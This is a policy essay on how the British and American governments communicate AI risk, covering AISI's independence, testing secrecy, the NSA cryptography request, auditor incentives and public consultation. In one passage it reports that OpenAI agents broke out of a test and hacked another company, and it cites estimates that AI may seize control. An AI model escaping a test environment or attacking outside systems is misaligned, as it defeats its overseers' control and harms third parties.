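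*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the campaign group Pull The Plug, calls such warnings "criti-hype", meaning criticism that advertises a technology by exaggerating its power. Jones mainly criticises Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Jones says that Coxon gave little detail and no evidence. He also criticises Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI will kill all humans in roughly the next ten years at 10 per cent. Jones complains that journalists repeated the round number and seldom asked where it came from. He points to a history of bad predictions, such as Bill Gates's claim in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years.

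Part of this criticism applies to the British government. Burnham told MPs that conversations with the AI companies had partly prompted his intervention, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. Onwurah complained in September that Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's AI plan, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing a public research agency. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), a newsletter that takes the risk of self-improving AI seriously, concedes that most of the evidence for that risk "still comes from the labs themselves". Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and claims that its product is frighteningly powerful may appeal to investors.

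A company's warning is weak evidence if the company would have issued it whether or not it was true. But these warnings can hurt the industry as well as help it, because they invite regulation and help people who are suing it. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Coxon told the public the fear was "not a marketing stunt". He had given up his job, which, like John Gummer's beefburger, is good evidence that he meant what he said but no evidence that he was right.

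The companies' opponents give similar warnings. In November the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) attacked Anthropic for pursuing the technology it warns about. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause told American senators that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked for binding government standards, arguing that companies could not be trusted to write their own. These groups have nothing to gain from making Anthropic look impressive, but they may depend on the same company figures. If so, they add independent judgement without adding independent evidence.

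Researchers' opinions have the same limit. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced models. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports a warning from some of the field's pioneers about a rapid "intelligence explosion". Ball would reply that these researchers are insiders too, though calls to slow or stop development are hard to explain as marketing.

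Incidents and outside measurements are better evidence. Jones wrote that "loss of control" had never come to pass, but three months earlier OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company. He also wrote that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement. He is right that nobody has shown AI building better AI without human involvement, and AISI agrees that this is highly uncertain. But Way Into AI cites a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that AI is roughly doubling Anthropic's pace of research. This supports the claim that AI already speeds up AI development, but it doesn't show how far the process will go.

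Ball's point about failed predictions is strongest for dates and probabilities. The forecast dates in *AI 2027* were moved later during 2025 and then sharply earlier in 2026, according to Way Into AI. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, thinks the chance that AI will seize control within a year is closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, while Hubinger's 10 per cent is for human extinction over about a decade. A government that repeated either figure as a measurement would be miscalibrated.

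But a government can also be miscalibrated by dismissing a warning because it dislikes the people who gave it. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that the industry's leaders may have selfish reasons for backing a slowdown, but still think ignoring the danger could be catastrophic. Ministers therefore need to support the warning with evidence that the companies did not supply. AISI's figures on cyber tasks provide such evidence, while its statement about AI building AI provides much less.

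### Secrecy in the United States

The American government has a process for testing advanced models before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to them up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). In November The Information published *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

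Officials have a case for keeping some of this secret. If they published the exact test questions, developers could train their models to pass, and a detailed account of a model's failures might show criminals what to use it for. Neither reason justifies hiding the rules: which risks the government tests for, what counts as a pass, and what happens to a model that fails. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of persuasion, people can interpret an agency's approval because they know its rule. An American who hears that an AI model has been through government testing but doesn't know the rule has learned almost nothing about whether it is safe, and can't give the government credit for its tests even if they are excellent.

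In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026) says the agency wanted a small team to carry out any further work in coordination with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause.

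The US government publicly acknowledged that there was a problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, describes a public statement by the NSA and two other American bodies about recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight large technology companies issued their own and joined the government in urging a rapid move to "post-quantum" cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. People could start upgrading without knowing how the attacks worked.

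### Withholding a detail and withholding a risk

Secrecy is easiest to justify when a fact would help an attacker much more than it would help the people at risk. For years, people who find a software flaw have told the maker privately, often allowed about 90 days for a repair, and then published the flaw. This protects users during the delay and sets a deadline so that the maker can't ignore the problem indefinitely.

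The same reasoning can be applied to different pieces of information about AI.

| Information | Who could misuse it | What people lose if it stays secret | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to carry out a new attack on encryption | Criminals and hostile states | Little, if they are told to upgrade | Not until most systems are safe |
| That current encryption is getting weaker | Rivals, who learn that attacks are worth looking for | The chance to upgrade in time | Yes |
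| The exact questions in a safety test | Developers who want an easy pass | Little, if independent experts can see them | No |
| What counts as a pass, and what follows a failure | Hardly anyone | Any idea of what a pass means | Yes |
| How many AI-assisted attacks took place last month | Hardly anyone | A sense of how big the problem is | Yes |

People can still protect themselves if a government withholds the details of a risk, but not if it doesn't tell them the risk exists. They also can't ask what the government is doing about a risk they don't know about. Those who find out later will have reason to doubt everything else they heard in the meantime.

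The distinction is not always clear, because knowing that a risk exists can itself be a useful clue. Once the world knew in 1945 that an atomic bomb worked, every other government knew that it was possible to build one. A codebreaker who hears that AI has found a weakness in a particular cipher knows where to look. A government can reduce this problem by describing the danger broadly and the remedy precisely, as the Americans did when they told people to change their encryption. Hints are worse than either silence or a clear warning, because they can frighten readers without giving them anything to act on. Mowshowitz, for example, quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare as saying that there are things worse than cracking RSA 2048, a widely used form of encryption.

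Officials also have a motive to overuse the security argument, because when a fact would embarrass a minister, they can say it would help an enemy. Narayan's figure of 1,352 vulnerabilities shows how much they can safely disclose once engineers have fixed the flaws. Refusing to release even the outline of a testing framework is much harder to defend on security grounds.

Pausing research goes further than secrecy, because it stops even the government from learning about weaknesses. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, since nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The NSA's request makes most sense if the American companies are well ahead of everyone else, because a short pause would give people time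 to upgrade before anyone hostile found the same weaknesses. If rivals are close behind, a pause mainly delays defenders from finding and fixing those weaknesses.

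## How can a government earn trust without promoting confidence?

A government can earn trust by having AI assessed by people who gain nothing from its wider use, and by committing in advance to publish what they find. Britain already has arrangements of this kind for food, official statistics and public-sector software. There is some good evidence that these arrangements can make assessors more truthful, but little evidence that they raise public trust. Ministers can also turn any of them back into promotion.

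### Separating assessment from promotion

Britain separated protecting food consumers from promoting farm produce before the BSE inquiry reported. Parliament passed the Food Standards Act in 1999, and the Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000. Its main legal purpose is to protect public health and consumers' other interests in food, and it has no duty to help farmers sell their produce. No minister runs the agency, which answers to Parliament through health ministers. The Act also lets it publish its advice to ministers, so a minister who ignores a warning can't count on keeping it secret.

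On the day the inquiry reported, the agency's first chairman, Sir John Krebs, promised that vital information about food risks would "never again" be withheld from the public. According to Just Food, he also said that the report created no immediate need for new BSE safety measures, and that the agency's board would discuss its implications at a public meeting. Krebs's statement about safety measures was a reassurance, but people could hear the reasons for it at the meeting.

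Nobody knows how much the agency did for public trust. There is no trust rating from before it opened to compare with later ones, and BSE became much rarer in cattle after it opened, which might have calmed people anyway. Two years after it opened, only a minority of people felt confident in how the government regulated GM food. In the agency's own surveys in the early 2020s, roughly seven in ten or more of those who knew something about it trusted it to do its job. That is a high level of trust, but it doesn't show that the agency's independence caused it.

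Although the agency was independent of farmers, critics still accused it of promotion. They said that under Krebs it favoured GM food and disparaged organic food, and a 2005 review by the Labour peer Brenda Dean found that many of the people she consulted agreed. The Act also did not fully protect the agency's remit, and in 2010 ministers took nutrition policy in England away from it.

### Where AISI sits

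AISI has no statutory basis. In July 2026 Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for AISI and the government's plans to spread AI. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector would move to the Cabinet Office. The reorganisation therefore kept assessment and promotion in the same department and brought both closer to the Prime Minister.

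AISI now sits alongside an AI Taskforce, which is responsible for carrying out the government's AI strategy and leading adoption across the public sector. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) sets out the Taskforce's reporting lines. Narayan leads it, and it reports to him and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo. Its chair, the former chief scientific adviser Lord Vallance, reports directly to Burnham. The announcement places AISI in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet but doesn't specify whom it reports to. When Byrne complained about AISI's slow reply to his committee, he copied the letter to Narayan, who holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. The minister MPs approach about AISI is therefore also in charge of AI adoption.

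Some of the staff overlap too. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, previously AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, would also be security adviser to the Taskforce. She may well make the Taskforce more careful, but she will be advising a programme whose risks AISI may have to assess.

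It is also unclear who decides what AISI publishes, since the July announcements did not name anyone. In a statement of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, described itself as "an independent evaluator" and said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, holding back information that was proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. These are reasonable grounds for secrecy, but "sensitive" could cover anything that embarrasses a minister. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model shows that an agency can mislead people through its choice of tests without making a false statement.

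The UK government already uses AISI's work in its publicity. Its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* calls the work "visible proof of the UK's commitment to responsible AI development". But AISI's tests are evidence about the models tested, and would be evidence of the government's commitment only if ministers acted on the failures. AISI was more careful in 2024, when it said that it did not aim to designate any system "safe" and that its evaluations were not comprehensive.

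The rules for official statistics offer a model for deciding who controls publication. Under a statutory code, a department's chief statistician, rather than its minister, decides the content and timing of a release, and the department announces the date in advance. The unemployment figures therefore come out on time whether they are good or bad. A similar rule would require AISI to list every model it tests, set a date for publishing each result, and give a reason whenever it withholds one. An outsider with security clearance could check the reasons.

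People who want to change AISI's status disagree about what it should become. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, without the powers of a regulator. The campaign group ControlAI wants AISI to be an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. Pressure also comes from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for a new oversight body with enforcement powers, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). Companies might share more with a purely technical body because it couldn't punish them, but it could do little if they ignored its findings.

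Even if AISI were independent of ministers, it would still depend on the companies it tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make them share their models. In September the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and AISI regained access only after 17 days. An assessor that needs a company's permission has a reason to avoid offending it, so a legal right of access may matter as much as changing who AISI reports to.

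There is also a case for keeping AISI near the Prime Minister. Its directors could take their November warning straight to Burnham, whereas a distant agency might have struggled to get his attention. The BSE affair suggests that separation alone would not have prevented the reassurances. But AISI could gain control over its own publications without losing its access to Burnham.

Formal independence may not be enough if ministers can still edit what an assessor writes. In October 2026 the Australian government was accused of vetting a letter from an independent inquiry into AI, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). Even if any vetting was harmless, readers could no longer be sure the letter contained everything the inquiry had wanted to say.

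### Rules for communicating evidence

Even an independent assessor can choose misleading words. In *Five rules for evidence communication* (2020), Michael Blastland, Alexandra Freeman and colleagues advise experts to inform rather than persuade, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainty, state the quality of the evidence, and warn people about misinformation they are likely to encounter. Kerr's experiments on balanced texts provide some evidence for these rules, but they also suggest that a ministry that follows them may lose some public support for its plans.

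Suppose that a pensions department has tested software that looks for missing documents in people's claims. Its press office might write this announcement:

> Pensioners will get their money faster thanks to cutting-edge AI. Our safe and trusted assistant checks claims with 96 per cent accuracy and has already cut waiting times by three days. The public can have full confidence that AI is working for them.

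Someone following the five rules might write this one:

> From March, three pension offices will use software to look for missing documents in new claims. In a trial of 2,000 claims, it failed to flag 50 of the 200 incomplete claims and wrongly queried 30 of the 1,800 complete ones. Allowing for chance, it probably misses between 19 and 31 per cent of incomplete claims like these. The evidence is limited because we tested only typed claims in one office, and our own staff marked the results. Waiting times there fell from 24 days to 21, but we also hired more staff, so we don't know how much the software helped. A wrong query could delay your claim by about a week. The software does not decide who gets a pension, and you can ask a member of staff to check your claim instead. We will publish results from all three offices on 1 September, and we will stop using the software if it misses more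 than 35 per cent of incomplete claims.

Every number in the first announcement is true. The software made 80 mistakes in 2,000 claims, which is 96 per cent accuracy. But software that passed every claim without checking it would have been 90 per cent accurate, because 90 per cent of the claims were complete. Claimants need to know that they should still check their own documents, and the second version tells them.

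The second version avoids false balance by not presenting the benefits and harms as equal. It also states what the software does, which addresses a likely rumour that a computer will decide who gets a pension. A reader can later check whether the department kept its promises about publishing results and stopping.

A department could still promote its tools by using the candid style only for those that did well. To prevent this, it would have to commit to the format and publication date before the trial began, as researchers do when they register a medical trial.

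The rule on misinformation is also easy to abuse, because officials can apply the word to any criticism. Hannah Mary Goodlad, Scotland's public finance minister, said in November 2026 that misinformation had "created a genuine feeling of concern" about AI, after 6,000 people protested in Edinburgh. *'We need to take the public with us on AI'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that she also called people "rightfully concerned" and said the government should listen to them. Both statements may be true, but a minister who blames misinformation should identify the false claim and correct it, because otherwise people with accurate information can't tell whether she is dismissing them too.

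### Records of government AI use

People can't judge a government's use of AI if they don't know where the government uses it. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, British public bodies publish a record of each tool that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions affecting them. Each record has a short summary for general readers and a longer section for specialists. The form has questions about who owns and supplied the tool, what data it uses, how well it performs, what could go wrong and how staff oversee it.

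The government published the standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. Compliance was poor at first. In March 2025 the Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records had appeared by January. In a 2023 survey of 87 government bodies, the National Audit Office had found that 37 per cent were using AI and 70 per cent were testing or planning uses of it.

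More records have appeared since, but a rising count doesn't prove that departments are complying. A hundred records would be full compliance if the rules covered a hundred tools, but only a quarter of what is required if they covered 400. To show compliance, departments would need to publish the number of records and the number of tools covered, along with the number of tools they had exempted for reasons such as national security.

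Few members of the public will ever read a record. The most important readers are the go-betweens Moore described, such as journalists and campaigners, who can notice that two departments bought the same faulty product. They need error rates to do this, but a department can easily fill in the form with a description of the benefits and a vague assurance about performance. A register will also make the government look better than it should if it leaves out tools that departments tried and abandoned. Records of those tools might be the most useful to other departments considering a similar purchase.

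### Who pays the assessor?

A company can ask an independent firm to check its AI product, and publish the result. In June 2026 the government and BCS, the professional body for information technology, set up a consortium to help the firms that do this work. Under the 2025 plan, the consortium would draft a voluntary code of ethics and set out the skills assessors need and the information developers should give them. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026), the consortium aims to build trust in AI and help the economy grow through responsible adoption.

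A code of ethics may help, but the more basic problem is that companies usually choose and pay their own assessors. An assessor who fails too many products may lose customers to one who passes them.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to have their pollution audited each year. Under the usual system, each plant hired its own auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely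 to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited polluted less.

The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money. Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model, and a dishonest assessor is easier to catch if someone else can repeat the measurement. But a government could copy most of the design. AI companies would pay into a fund, an official body would pick a qualified assessor for each product, and a second firm would recheck a random sample.

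Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of testing firms, could certify AI assessors who meet requirements that AISI helps set. This would give the official body a list to choose from. Certification alone would not remove the conflict of interest, because a certified firm still needs customers.

Their proposal also shows how assurance can turn into promotion of the assurance industry. They want AISI to help British assurance firms win business, and they cite a government estimate that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also hopes that Britain can become a leading exporter of AI assurance. The customers who pay for the tests are mostly companies that want to pass, though an exporter known for strictness might still do well if buyers of AI products demand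 strict tests. A duty to help the industry grow would make it harder for AISI to announce that a leading British assessor's certificates were worthless.

### Giving a public panel something to decide

A government can't tell from error rates what people want from AI, so it has to ask them. Early in 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, and a health research centre in Manchester ran two citizens' juries on AI. The 18 members of each jury spent five days hearing from experts and discussing whether accuracy matters more than being able to explain a decision. They considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching kidney donors to patients, choosing job applicants, and deciding which offenders to send on a rehabilitation programme.

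Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) reported that the jurors generally put accuracy first in the two medical cases but gave explanations more weight in recruitment and criminal justice. Respondents to NatCen's survey had ranked explanation above accuracy for AI in general. A minister who relied on such a survey might insist on explanations in stroke diagnosis, where the jurors preferred accuracy.

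The juries' findings could inform guidance the regulator was writing on how organisations should explain AI decisions. The regulator published the guidance with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020, and one of its four principles was to consider the context, which was also the jurors' main conclusion. The regulator might have reached the same view without them, and 36 people can't represent the country. The jurors also had no say in whether organisations should use AI for these purposes at all.

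Organisers can legitimately consult people on a narrow question if they admit that it is narrow. Consultation becomes promotion when officials invite people to discuss whether to do something that ministers have already decided to do. Goodlad said that Scotland "will do AI, but we will do it in our way", which leaves people to influence only how it does so. In *GM Nation?*, the organisers had to press a minister to say how she would use the results. A government could avoid suspicion by stating publicly, before a panel meets, which decision is still open and who will make it. Afterwards, the minister would accept or reject each recommendation and give reasons.

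### What a ministry would measure

A ministry with a target for public trust will be tempted to promote AI, because bad news makes the target harder to meet. It could instead set targets that it can meet by telling people unwelcome facts.

| What to measure | What would count as success | How a ministry could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between the errors people expect from a system and the errors found in tests | The gap gets smaller, whether trust rises or falls | Ask only about systems that work well |
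| How expectations change after a system gets worse | People expect more errors from that system, but not from others | Bury the news, then say that nobody reacted |
| Who first makes a serious fault public | The government discloses faults before journalists find them | Call most faults minor |
| Whether test results come out on the promised date | Good and bad results are equally punctual | Promise dates only for tests it expects to go well |
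| Whether people know how to challenge a decision made with AI | More of those affected know, and can get a person to review it | Advertise a review that never changes anything |

Suppose a government chatbot gives wrong answers to 5 per cent of questions, and people expect about 5 per cent. An update then raises the error rate to 15 per cent. The government announces the fault, and people come to expect 14 per cent. A trust score would fall, and the minister would have to explain the failure, but the announcement would have reduced the error in public expectations from 10 percentage points to 1. The chatbot would still need repair, so a ministry should report a system's performance separately from how accurately people judge it.

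If officials choose what to measure, they can still pick whatever makes them look good. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which already checks whether departments use figures honestly, could choose the systems for the survey and publish the results. It should include systems that people can't avoid, such as those that handle benefit claims.

None of these targets gives a ministry a reason to want less AI use when a product is poor. For that, the ministry would have to attach a condition to its adoption target, such as a rule that departments stop adding new users to any tool whose error rate exceeds a published limit. It could then announce a fault without also having to explain why it missed its target.
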